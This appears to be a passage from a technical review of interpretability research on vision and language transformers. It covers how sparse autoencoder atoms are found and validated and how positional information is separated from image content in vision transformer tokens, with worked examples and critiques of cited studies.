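*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that reconstruction improves with the number of active atoms much as it does in language models. This makes an entirely different kind of packing less likely, but the two kinds of model could still need different numbers of atoms. *Line of Sight* (2025) trained a single SAE on image and text tokens inside a vision-language model, with about five active atoms on average. Separate averages for image and text tokens would be a useful comparison, since the SAE and the host model would be the same for both.

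Width is also easy to control. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses CLIP-B/16, DINOv2-B, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, which all have 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. Measuring L0 on these four models with the criterion of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would remove several of the differences that complicate the present evidence.

### Words come from a list, patches do not

Text is certainly sparser than images at the input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each with its own vector. A dictionary with one atom for each vocabulary entry and one for each position could describe any token entering the first layer exactly, using two active atoms.

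Image patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary, as a language model's tokens do. The 3,072 colour values in a CLIP-B/32 patch vary almost continuously, and the patch's embedding need not be a sum of a few fixed vectors. In the first layer of CLIP-B/32, the penalty SAE for patch tokens already uses 989 atoms.

Images still aren't inherently dense, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and a short list of edges and textures can describe many patches well. The density of the input also doesn't determine the density of later layers, since a language model's deeper layers combine each word with its context, and a vision transformer's can reduce thousands of pixel values to "dog's ear". The difference between the two kinds of model should therefore be greatest in the early layers, so studies that compare only one layer can overstate or understate it.

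### How a causal mask reveals position

The two kinds of model also differ in how they can get information about a token's position. By the earlier argument about shuffled patches, attention in all directions cannot detect order without a position signal. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) contrasts this with causal attention, which can detect order without one.

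In a language model with a causal mask, token $i$ attends only to itself and the $i-1$ tokens before it. Suppose the first token carries a marker of strength 1, and an attention head gives these $i$ tokens equal weight. Token $i$ then receives the marker with strength $1/i$, so the second token gets 0.5, the fourth 0.25 and the tenth 0.1. An MLP can convert these values into positions. *StableMask* (2024) proves a similar result for a modified causal mask, showing that the first layer can recover absolute position with one attention head and two spare dimensions. In ViT-B/16, by contrast, every token attends to all 197 tokens, so each would receive the marker with the same strength, 1/197.

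Trained models use this possibility. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) found that causal language models without any position encoding performed nearly as well as standard ones across several datasets, model sizes and text lengths. Probes could recover approximate absolute positions throughout the network. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the models estimate how many tokens come before each one.

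A second clue to position is that tokens close together in the text can get similar vectors, even without a position signal. If a head averages all the tokens it can attend to, the averages at positions 10 and 11 share ten tokens and are almost the same. For unrelated token vectors of equal length, the cosine similarity between the averages at positions $i$ and $j$, with $i < j$, is about $\sqrt{i/j}$, which is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11 but only 0.32 for positions 10 and 100.

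Position encoding by itself can't explain the gap in L0, because GPT-2 and CLIP both add a learned position vector to each token. The direction of attention might contribute. A token in GPT-2 can receive information only from earlier tokens, while a patch token in CLIP can receive it from the whole image. Measuring L0 in text models that attend in both directions, such as BERT, would help separate the effect of attention direction from that of images.

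### Curved features in language models

Language models don't perfectly fit the picture of separate, nearly orthogonal directions either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite work by Engels and colleagues that found some concepts arranged in circles. Vompa cites the same work, with the days of the week as an example, and another study that found numbers arranged along a helix.

If the seven days of the week are represented by vectors of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle, the vectors occupy only two dimensions. Neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and days three steps apart have a similarity of −0.90. An SAE that gave each day its own atom would therefore have a dictionary with high coherence, even if it recovered the days perfectly.

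Vompa argues that such circles are compatible with linear representation, because a linear readout can separate each day's point from the others. He is right in this example, since the dot product with Monday's vector is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 identifies Monday. But linear readout is only part of the hypothesis. Moving further along Monday's direction doesn't make a day more Monday-like, and "one day later" is a rotation of about 51 degrees, which adding a single vector can't reproduce for all seven days.

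Strongly overlapping atoms therefore don't distinguish DINOv2 from language models. A language model's dictionary could contain both close neighbours and nearly opposite pairs just because it has atoms for the days of the week.

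## How far can sparse autoencoders be trusted to show the real features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns a dictionary for any set of vectors, even pure noise. If tokens were spread evenly over all directions in 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,000 random atoms would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with a given token, and eight well-chosen atoms would explain about 17% of the token's squared length. The DINOv2-B dictionary explains 88% of the variance with eight atoms, so the tokens clearly have structure. But that structure may not consist of separate feature directions, because tight clusters of tokens would also be easy to reconstruct.

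We can treat the atoms as the model's own features only if the encoder can pick out features of that shape and training finds the same atoms each time. Tests on DINOv2 give reasons to doubt both.

### Each encoder suits a certain shape of concept

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that an SAE can find only the concepts that suit its encoder. An atom represents a concept cleanly only if its receptive field, the set of tokens on which it fires, contains all the tokens with the concept and no others.

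In a ReLU SAE, an atom fires when its encoder's dot product with the token, plus an offset, is positive. Its receptive field is therefore a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged, which moves the boundary but keeps it flat. In a TopK SAE, an atom's value must also be among the k largest, so its receptive field consists of wedges that spread out from a single point. These wedges can separate concepts that lie in different directions, but not concepts that lie in the same direction at different distances.

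Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), which measures how far the token $a$ is from a learned point $w_i$ for each atom:

$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}(-\lambda d), \qquad d_i = \|a - w_i\|^2.$$

Sparsemax shifts all entries by the same amount and sets negative ones to zero, with the shift chosen so that the results sum to 1. If the squared distances to three points are 0.2, 0.5 and 3, and $\lambda = 1$, the strengths are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. With $\lambda = 4$, they are 1, 0 and 0. An atom is therefore active only near its own point, and the number of active atoms can vary.

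| Encoder | Where an atom fires | Concepts it suits | Active atoms per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Linearly separable | Varies |
| TopK | Wedges from one point | Separable by angle, with equal dimension | Fixed |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Separable by distance | Varies |

### Testing the encoders on known clusters

Hindupur and colleagues tested the argument on six generated clusters of points in a plane, each cluster standing for a concept. The centres were spaced 60° apart around the origin, at alternating distances of 1 and 3. The three inner centres lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so any straight line that cuts off an inner cluster also cuts off at least one outer cluster. At most about half the points on that side of the line can therefore belong to the inner cluster.

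The F1 score measures how well an atom matches a concept. It combines precision (the share of the atom's firings that fall on the concept's points) with recall (the share of the concept's points on which the atom fires), and a perfect score is 1. For an inner cluster, a straight boundary can score at most about 0.67. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders scored 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

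Another test used clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK reduced the error to below 20% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other encoders used more atoms for clusters with more dimensions, and their error was below 20% in almost every case. The comparison did not include BatchTopK, the method used for the 32,000-atom dictionary. This objection applies less to BatchTopK because it is more flexible.

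Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs with 200 atoms on real tokens from DINOv2-B, using about 1,500 images from each of ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE's best atoms matched the classes most closely, with a perfect F1 score for tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump. The scores of ReLU and JumpReLU varied between classes, which the researchers take as a sign that some classes are less linearly separable than others.

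This interpretation seems doubtful. Darcet and colleagues' linear probe could pick the right class out of 1,000 from most patch tokens of the largest DINOv2 model. Ten classes as different as a fish and a gas pump should be much easier to separate. The ReLU encoder could probably have represented them, but its training rewards sparse reconstruction rather than having one atom per class.

The test also favours SpaDE, because classes that never occur together resemble separate clusters. With only 200 atoms in 768 dimensions, the SAEs did not need superposition. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts. It remains open whether SpaDE would separate "fur" from "brown", which often occur in the same patch.

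### Retraining gives different atoms

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues measured how much a dictionary changes with retraining by pairing each atom $D_i$ from one run with an atom $D'_{\pi(i)}$ from another, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that gives the highest average similarity:

$$\mathrm{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D_i \cdot D'_{\pi(i)}.$$

Four TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2, differing only in their random seed, had a stability of 0.54 with 2,000 atoms, about 200 of them active per token. Two sets of random directions would score at most about 0.12, so the runs partly agreed. In one comparison between two runs, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one had a similarity of at most 0.58 to any concept in the other.

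Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that half the concepts return when a sparse autoencoder is retrained and half are new. But the average similarity between runs would be the same if each concept's atom came back rotated by 57°. The full distribution of similarities would show which description is closer, and anyone making a claim about a single atom should report whether it returns after retraining.

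Their remedy is the constraint behind the 32,000-atom dictionary, which builds atoms from the centres of token clusters:

$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

The cluster centres $C$ stay fixed during training, and the averaging weights $W$ keep $WC$ inside the convex hull of the tokens, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. The cluster centres do not reach the most extreme tokens, so the relaxed version adds a correction $\Lambda$ with a small maximum length.

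| Measure on DINOv2 | TopK SAE | Relaxed archetypal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | 0.542 | 0.927 |
| Variance explained | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Average of 1 minus an atom's similarity to the nearest real token | 0.551 | 0.060 |
| Coherence | 0.728 | 0.973 |
| Stable rank | 141.6 | 5.9 |

The archetypal dictionary reconstructs almost as well as the TopK one, but its atoms are much less spread out across directions. Stable rank is usually defined as the atoms' total squared length divided by their squared length along the strongest direction. By that definition, the strongest direction accounts for 17% of the total in the archetypal dictionary and 0.7% in the TopK one.

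Two types of SAE produced very different geometries from the same model, at almost the same reconstruction quality. This strengthens the suspicion that the clusters and steep spectrum of the 32,000-atom dictionary come partly from the constraint on its atoms.

Stability also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a method that always returned the same wrong atoms would score 1. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts at a cluster centre, so runs that share these centres start from the same dictionary, which may account for some of the gain in stability.

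Fel and colleagues therefore also tested the SAEs on images whose contents they knew. They made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20 and trained SAEs with one atom for each object in the set. For each object, they chose the atom and threshold that best predicted its presence. With DINOv2, the average accuracy was 94.5% for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81.4% for TopK. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, depending on the size of the set, which makes the TopK result less impressive.

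They also compared atoms with the weights of a supervised ViT's classifier. With 32,000 atoms, the average similarity between a class's weights and the closest atom rose from 0.29 with TopK to 0.50 with the loosest archetypal version. This supports the archetypal atoms, but a classifier's weights may point towards the average token of a class, which would favour atoms built from averages.

### Can people understand the atoms?

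In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether atoms have meanings that someone else can use. They trained 27 SAEs with 12,288 atoms each, one for every combination of three SAE types, three models and three image collections. The SAE types were ReLU with a sparsity penalty, TopK, and matching pursuit. The models were a small DINOv2 with 384 numbers per token, a supervised ViT, and SigLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

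Their main measure is the autointerpretability score. For each atom, they divided images into a 4 × 4 grid, and an image model described every cell in words. A language model read the descriptions of five images on which the atom fired strongly, along with the atom's strengths, and proposed a concept. It then predicted the atom's strength in each cell of ten other images, using only that concept and the images' descriptions. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, averaged over 200 atoms with high average activity.

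The SAE atoms had some predictable meaning. Matching pursuit SAEs scored between 0.28 and 0.43. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the descriptions for one ReLU SAE, its score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the language model wasn't just guessing a typical pattern. In the final layer of DINOv2, SAE atoms scored 0.35 on bird photographs, while individual entries of the token scored 0.28.

Sixteen people also did the task for two atoms, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, which is encouraging but imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

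Good reconstruction did not guarantee interpretable atoms. The TopK SAEs explained 90% to 99% of the variance but scored only 0.02 to 0.16 for interpretability. Most of the standard measures correlated weakly with one another and with the autointerpretability score. Sparser SAEs tended to have more coherent dictionaries, although under the linear representation hypothesis sparsity and low coherence should occur together. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to verify that an SAE is interpretable.

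The conclusion is reasonable, but these SAEs are a weak test of the hypothesis. The ReLU versions used about 6,100 atoms per token and the TopK versions about 2,450, both far more than the number of dimensions in a token. Only the matching pursuit SAEs, with 100 atoms, were at all sparse. Sparsity also barely varied within each type, so the correlations with sparsity mostly reflect differences between the three types.

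The ReLU dictionaries also have the same coherence, 0.2111, for both ViT and SigLIP on all three image collections, close to the roughly 0.20 expected of random atoms. Most likely, training barely moved the dictionaries from a shared random start. Yet some of these SAEs scored 0.35 for interpretability, as high as several matching pursuit SAEs. The encoder, which determines when an atom fires, may have learned more than the dictionary did, but a language model may also be able to produce a passable description of a nearly random direction.

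One of the disagreements between measures comes partly from how the monosemanticity score is defined. The score averages the similarity of all pairs of images, weighting each pair by how strongly both images activate the atom, but it doesn't divide by the total weight. An atom that fires at full strength on ten identical images out of 1,000 would score 0.00009. Selective atoms therefore get low scores even when their meaning is clear.

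Descriptions of image cells also lose visual detail, as Chiaburu and colleagues point out, so a low autointerpretability score may come from flaws in the captions rather than in the atom.

### Checking a claim about an atom

Suppose a researcher claims that an atom represents dogs' ears and that the model uses it to recognise dogs, because removing the atom lowered accuracy. Four checks would make this claim more convincing, and they apply equally to atoms that seem to represent position.

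A reconstruction baseline shows how much of the change comes from the SAE itself. The researcher replaces the tokens with their reconstructions but leaves every atom in place. If accuracy falls from 85% to 80% at this step and then to 78% when the atom is removed, the atom accounts for only two of the seven points lost. Joseph and colleagues found that SAE reconstructions sometimes even lowered the model's loss, especially for CLIP's class token in later layers, perhaps because they removed noise. That improvement could hide the damage from removing a useful atom.

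Adding the reconstruction error back avoids the problem. After removing atom $i$ from the reconstruction $\hat a$, the researcher restores everything the SAE missed:

$$(\hat a - z_i D_i) + (a - \hat a) = a - z_i D_i.$$

The new token differs from the original only by the atom's contribution, so the atom can't have seemed important only because the SAE had lost other information about the ears.

Removing random atoms shows whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. In the residual replacement model, for example, removing random circuits had more than half the effect of removing the chosen ones. The random atoms should fire about as often as the ear atom and contribute vectors of similar length, since removing rare, weak atoms would be too easy a comparison. Interpretability scores need the same comparison, with random directions that fire equally often.

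Removing a concept's atom and measuring the change in the model's output tests whether the model uses the concept or merely contains it. If the model uses the ear atom to recognise dogs, removing it should lower the scores of dog classes more than those of vehicle classes. To test what the model's own layers use, the edit must happen before the last layer. The 32,000-atom dictionary for DINOv2 describes the model's output, so editing it can test only probes attached afterwards. If nothing changes, the model may still use the concept, because other atoms or tokens can carry the same information.

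## How can position be told apart from image content inside a token?

Nearby patches in photographs often look alike, so similar tokens for neighbouring patches are weak evidence that a vision transformer stores position. Two neighbouring patches of blue sky, for example, contain nearly the same pixels and would get similar tokens even if their position were not encoded. A probe that predicts a patch's row correctly may also be detecting only image content, because sky is usually near the top of a photograph and grass near the bottom.

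To separate the two, researchers have to average one of them out, scramble it, or hold it fixed while they change the other.

### Averaging over many images

Write $a_p(x)$ for the token at grid location $p$ in image $x$. The additive split is

$$a_p(x) = \mu + m_p + r_p(x), \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}_{x,p}[a_p(x)], \qquad m_p = \mathbb{E}_x[a_p(x)] - \mu.$$

The overall mean $\mu$ is the same for every token. The location average $m_p$ is what tokens at location $p$ share across images, beyond $\mu$. Researchers usually treat the remainder $r_p(x)$ as content.

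In the toy example from the first section, fur was (10, 3, 4) in the top row and (10, −3, −4) in the bottom row, while sky was (−10, 3, 4) and (−10, −3, −4). If fur and sky are equally common in both rows, the overall mean is zero and the location averages are (0, 3, 4) for the top row and (0, −3, −4) for the bottom. Subtracting these averages leaves (10, 0, 0) for fur and (−10, 0, 0) for sky, so position and content separate perfectly.

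Now suppose that three quarters of the top patches show sky and three quarters of the bottom ones show fur. The location averages become (−5, 3, 4) and (5, −3, −4). The −5 appears only because top patches usually show sky, and it would appear even in a model with no position signal. Computing the averages on images with shuffled patches avoids this, because every location then receives the same mix of content.

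Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, developed the split for language models, with an extra term for the average of each text. It resembles analysis of variance (ANOVA), which attributes variation to separate factors. In GPT-2, the location averages spread over only about 11 of the 768 dimensions and traced a smooth curve, often a spiral. They were also nearly at right angles to the text averages, with an overlap of about 0.05, compared with the paper's random baseline of about 0.1. The overlap was higher in Llama 2, a model with rotary encoding, at 0.19 to 0.32. The low-dimensional structure survived in the language model BLOOM when its input was random tokens, so typical content can't be the only cause.

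*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) applies the same averages to larger language models. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026) builds a text model that processes meaning, absolute position and relative position in three separate streams. The absolute-position stream formed a smooth two-dimensional shape without being trained to.

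*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the split to images. In a supervised ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-B, a linear probe read position almost perfectly from the early tokens and with about 20% accuracy from the last ones. The probe performed at chance on the remainder, and the paper presents this as confirmation that the split isolates position from content.

This result follows from the arithmetic, because the remainder averages to zero at every location by construction and a linear probe can't tell apart locations with the same average. The test would catch a programming error, but it can't show that the remainder is free of position.

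Suppose that a model records the row of fur but not of sky. Fur is still (10, 3, 4) or (10, −3, −4), while sky is (−10, 0, 0) in both rows. With equal amounts of each, the remainders are:

| Patch | Remainder |
|---|---|
| Fur, top row | (10, 1.5, 2) |
| Sky, top row | (−10, −1.5, −2) |
| Fur, bottom row | (10, −1.5, −2) |
| Sky, bottom row | (−10, 1.5, 2) |

Both rows average to zero, so a linear probe can't tell them apart. But the first two numbers always have the same sign in the top row and opposite signs in the bottom row, so comparing their signs identifies the row. When position and content interact like this, an additive split leaves information about position in the part labelled content. A nonlinear probe on that part would be a better test of whether position information remains.

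Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, add a term for the interaction:

$$\mathrm{ViT}(x) \approx f(x) + g(E_{\mathrm{pos}}) + h(x, E_{\mathrm{pos}}).$$

Here $E_{\mathrm{pos}}$ stands for the position embeddings. The terms are estimated by feeding the model many crops of one image, so that the same piece of the scene appears at many grid locations. The content term $f$ must follow the scene as the crop moves, and the location term $g$ must stay fixed to the grid. The term $h$ is the remainder that $f$ and $g$ don't capture, and training pushes it towards zero.

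On a segmentation test with DINOv2, the content term scored 67.8 when fitted alone, 70.8 when fitted with the location term, and 70.9 when the interaction term was added as well. An additive split therefore seems adequate for this purpose, although the penalty on $h$ limited how much the interaction term could contribute.

### Measuring spatial structure by shuffling patches

Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, measures how far similarity between tokens follows distance on the grid. The spatial similarity-distance correlation (SSDC) is

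$$\mathrm{SSDC} = \rho_{\mathrm{Spearman}}\big(\{S_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{-D_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big),$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of two patch tokens and $D_{ij}$ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between their patches. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so SSDC is 1 if closer pairs are always more similar and 0 if similarity ignores distance.

The toy image from the first section, with fur on the left and sky on the right, has an SSDC of 0.87. If we delete the position numbers and keep only (10, 0, 0) and (−10, 0, 0), the image content alone still gives a score of 0.5, because each fur patch sits next to another fur patch.

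Random permutation at inference (RPI) removes this contribution by shuffling the patch contents, leaving the position signals in place, and then measuring SSDC on the grid as usual. For the toy image without position, the average SSDC over all possible shuffles is exactly zero. With the position numbers restored, the average is 0.17, which comes from stored position. It is low because the toy tokens store only the row and their content is much stronger than the position signal.

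A high SSDC under RPI shows that position makes nearby tokens similar, but a low SSDC doesn't prove that position information is absent. A model could tag each location with an unrelated vector, which would make location easy to decode without making neighbours more alike.

Mannes and colleagues, in their later study of pretrained models, also remove the position signal from the shuffled images to obtain a floor. For RoPE models they rescale the score as

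$$\frac{\text{observed} - \text{floor}}{\text{intact} - \text{floor}},$$

so that 0 means no position-driven structure and 1 means as much as in the intact model.

### Training with and without a position signal

Mannes trained small vision transformers of about 22 million parameters from scratch on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset. Each model used learned APE, fixed sine and cosine vectors, RoPE, or no position signal. Most results are averages over four training runs. The study is a single-author preprint that tests one model size, and Mannes leaves open whether the results extend to larger or pretrained models.

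Untrained models without a position signal already scored between 0.57 and 0.64 on SSDC. Some of this may come from averaging the similarity table over a batch of images, which cancels much of what is specific to each image. An SSDC of 0.6 on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence of learned position.

After training, models without a position signal had a lower SSDC in the first layer, but it rose sharply over the early layers and kept growing. Under RPI, SSDC fell to about zero in every layer, as expected from the first section's argument about shuffled patches, since randomly rearranged tokens have an average SSDC of zero.

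SSDC remained substantial under RPI with all three kinds of position signal. With learned vectors or sine and cosine vectors, SSDC rose quickly and peaked within the first few layers. With RoPE, it grew gradually with depth.

A more informative control had position embeddings but received the patches in a new random order at every training step, so index 5 might hold the top left corner of one image and the middle of the next. These models also had an SSDC of about zero under RPI. Here the result wasn't guaranteed, because the network could still have used the embeddings to make tokens at nearby indices similar. Learning to do so apparently requires a stable link between index and place in the image.

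Models without a position signal can still learn where patches belong from their content. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Active Spatial Guidance*, trained networks with the DINOv3 architecture from scratch on ImageNet-100. Without any position signal, they classified less well than with APE or RoPE. Liu and colleagues then kept the position signal switched off but added a training task in which the network had to predict each patch's row and column from its final token. On a grid of $H$ rows, the target for row $i$ was

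$$t_i = \frac{i}{H-1},$$

and columns had the same kind of target. These models began training more slowly but ended with higher accuracy than those with RoPE.

A vision transformer without position encodings gets no direct information about where a patch is, so it has to infer this from the content of that patch and the others in the image. If we shuffled the patches, each would keep the same predicted position. A probe that predicts position accurately on ordinary images therefore doesn't show that the model has a position signal.

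### Does stored position make a model more robust?

Mannes also damaged the test images with heavy JPEG compression or blur, which disturb texture but keep the layout. The fragility score is the share of accuracy that a model loses:

$$\mathrm{FS} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on damaged images}}{\text{accuracy on clean images}}.$$

| Position signal | Clean accuracy | Fragility, JPEG | Fragility, blur |
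|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 69.0% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Sine and cosine vectors | 65.7% | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Learned APE | 64.1% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Learned APE, patches shuffled in training | 56.0% | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| None | 56.8% | 0.65 | 0.30 |

After JPEG compression, the RoPE model classified about 48% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for the model without a position signal. The shuffled control did barely better than the model without a signal, so having position embeddings isn't enough by itself.

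Mannes concludes that having a stable position signal matters more for robustness than the kind of signal. The JPEG results only partly support this, because the gap in fragility between RoPE and APE (0.14) is not much smaller than the gap between APE and no signal (0.21). Under blur, the spread among the three models with a stable signal is larger than the gap between the weakest of them and the shuffled control.

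A simpler explanation is that the fragile models are less accurate even on clean images, and a model that recognises objects less well may also fail more easily when the image is degraded. One could test this by stopping an APE model's training when its clean accuracy reaches 57% and comparing its fragility with that of the model without a position signal.

Mannes tested the cause more directly by multiplying the position embeddings of trained APE models by a factor between 0 and 1, without retraining, and measuring how much SSDC rose across the first block under RPI. Lowering the factor from 1 to 0.5 reduced this rise from 0.47 to 0.05 and increased JPEG fragility from 0.43 to 0.60. At a factor of 0.1, fragility was 0.65, the same as without a position signal.

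Position-driven structure and robustness clearly decline together. But weak embeddings also give later layers inputs unlike those in training, which could itself reduce robustness. Mannes acknowledges that the experiment can't rule this out.

### Moving the grid over the same content

Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry without Position?*, held the content fixed and changed the position. They took two overlapping crops of one image, shifted sideways by one, two or three patches, and compared the tokens of identical pixels. Then they gave matching patches the same position in both crops and compared them again. These are some of the cosine similarities for a shift of three:

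| Model | Position signal | Positions differ | Positions match |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | RoPE | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Supervised ViT | APE | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| CLIP | APE | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| DINOv2 | APE | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| SigLIP2 | APE | 0.69 | 0.62 |

For DINOv3, matching the positions removes almost 90% of the gap to perfect similarity, so position explains most of the difference. For DINOv2, it removes only about 11%. For SigLIP2, it lowers the similarity, and it does so for a shift of two as well. This contradicts the paper's claim that the correction works consistently across all models.

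Shi and colleagues argue that any difference between the tokens must come from position because the overlapping pixels are the same. But each token also takes in information from the rest of its crop through attention, and the two crops differ at the edges. These differences in context may account for much of the difference that remains between tokens in DINOv2.

Raw cosine similarity can mislead here as well. BEiT, a model trained to fill in hidden patches, scores above 0.999 in every version of this test. But its tokens for different patches of the same image are about as similar, so the high score is not evidence that BEiT matches content well.

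In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues used 370 stereo pairs, in which two side-by-side cameras photograph the same scene and each point shifts slightly along its row. They estimated the shift by comparing tokens between the images. The average error with DINOv2 was 12.6 pixels. The error rose to 38.1 pixels when they set the position embeddings to zero and to 65.3 when they shuffled the embeddings differently for each image, but fell to 9.9 when they used the same shuffle for both images.

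DINOv2's position embeddings need to match between the images, but they don't need to be in the right places. This is probably because most of the true shifts are smaller than one patch, so "no shift" is nearly the right answer. Two tokens with the same position information will produce that answer even if that position is wrong. The test is therefore good at detecting position information but is weaker evidence of whether a model represents the geometry of a scene.

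DINOv3, which uses RoPE, had an error of about 60 pixels whether or not the two images used the same shuffle. This is puzzling because two nearly identical images with identical rotations should still have nearly identical tokens.

Setting position embeddings to zero in a trained model is different from training without them. Zeroing them in DeiT raises the similarity between neighbouring tokens from 0.78 to 0.999, which shows how much the trained model relies on them. A model trained without position embeddings can adapt, and those that Mannes trained still reached 57% accuracy.

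### Why two position probes can disagree

Some studies use a probe to identify the exact patch, while others use one to estimate row and column as numbers. The results can look contradictory even when both are correct.

On a 16 × 16 grid, a coordinate probe with an $R^2$ of 0.8 explains 80% of the variance of each coordinate. Row numbers from 0 to 15 have a variance of 21.25, so the unexplained 20% is 4.25 and the typical error is $\sqrt{4.25} \approx 2.1$ patches per axis. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the estimate rounds to the right row about 19% of the time. If the row and column errors are also independent, the probe gets both right only about $0.19^2 \approx 4\%$ of the time.

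| $R^2$ for each coordinate | Typical error per axis | Exact patch named |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.1 patches | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.0 patch | 14% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 patches | 52% |

These are illustrative calculations, not measurements from a model. Two papers could describe the same tokens, with one reporting that position is 80% recoverable and the other that a probe finds the right patch only 4% of the time. Chance on this grid is 0.4%, so 4% is still about ten times chance.

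The exact-patch score can also be high while the coordinate score is low. Suppose a model arranges the 16 columns evenly around a circle, as some language models do with the days of the week. A linear classifier can identify every column without error, but the best linear estimate of the column number has an $R^2$ of only 0.62, because columns 0 and 15 are neighbours on the circle. A low coordinate score may therefore reflect the shape in which a model stores position, while a low exact-patch score may only mean that the position information is slightly blurred.

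## What happens to a position vector that is added to each patch?

A vision transformer with an absolute position embedding (APE) receives each patch's location only once, so any later use of the location depends on how the blocks transform the added vector. In the models researchers have examined, the first blocks turn this vector into a code for the patch's row and column. Later blocks compress the code, and in some models little of it remains at the last layer.

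### The grid in the learned vectors

The position vectors of the original vision transformer started training with no information about the grid, such as the fact that patch 15 of a 14 × 14 grid is directly below patch 1. After training, neighbouring locations had similar vectors, and so did locations in the same row or column. A map of the similarity between one location and all the others therefore tends to show a cross centred on that location.

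The simplest formula that produces a cross gives each row a vector $u_r$ and each column a vector $v_c$, and adds them:

$$p_{r,c} = u_r + v_c.$$

Suppose all these vectors have length 1 and every row vector is at right angles to every column vector. The cosine similarity of two locations is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(u_r \cdot u_{r'} + v_c \cdot v_{c'}).$$

If the vectors of distant rows are also at right angles, and so are those of distant columns, two patches at opposite ends of a row have a similarity of 0.5, and two in opposite corners have a similarity of 0. The sums of 14 row vectors and 14 column vectors span at most 27 dimensions, whereas 196 unrelated vectors can span 196. Learned position vectors follow the formula only roughly.

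A network can tell locations apart without giving neighbouring locations similar position vectors. Mannes and colleagues shuffled the trained position embeddings of four models, so that each location still had a fixed vector but neighbours no longer had similar ones. After two blocks, a linear probe still identified the exact patch almost 100% of the time. But SSDC, the correlation between token similarity and closeness on the grid, fell from 0.47–0.76 to about 0.01. Training therefore adds a grid-like arrangement beyond what is needed to identify a patch.

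The first blocks also rework the vector. In DINO, a probe identified 69% of locations from the tokens entering the first block but 97% from those entering the third. In a supervised ViT-B, the first MLP seems especially important. Mannes and colleagues ran the model on images with shuffled patches, then replaced this MLP's output with its output on the unshuffled images. That restored 80% to 83% of the SSDC that shuffling had removed by the final block.

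One control took the replacement from a different image to check that the restored structure came from position. SSDC stayed at about 0.73, while classification accuracy fell from 48.3% to 0.6%. However, neighbouring patches also resemble each other in the second image, which weakens this control. A replacement averaged over the dataset avoids most of this problem and still gave an SSDC of 0.56, compared with 0.26 for a replacement with shuffled positions.

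### Twenty atoms for rows and columns

Mannes and colleagues looked for position in four Base-size models with APE: a supervised ViT, DINO, and two other ImageNet classifiers, AugReg and SAM (unrelated to the Segment Anything model). For each model, they trained a TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the tokens after the second of the twelve blocks. Each SAE had 3,840 atoms, with 64 active per token.

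They then searched for atoms tied to rows or columns. An atom's row selectivity is

$$\frac{\text{mean strength in its most active row}}{\text{mean strength over the whole grid}}.$$

On a 14 × 14 grid, an atom that fires equally everywhere scores 1, one that fires equally in two rows scores 7, and one confined to a single row scores 14. For each of the 196 locations, the search kept the most row-selective and the most column-selective atom. Many locations shared the same atoms, so it returned only 20 distinct atoms in the supervised ViT and between 18 and 24 in the other models. Their average selectivity ranged from 5.2 to 9.8, about what an atom firing in a band of one to three rows would score.

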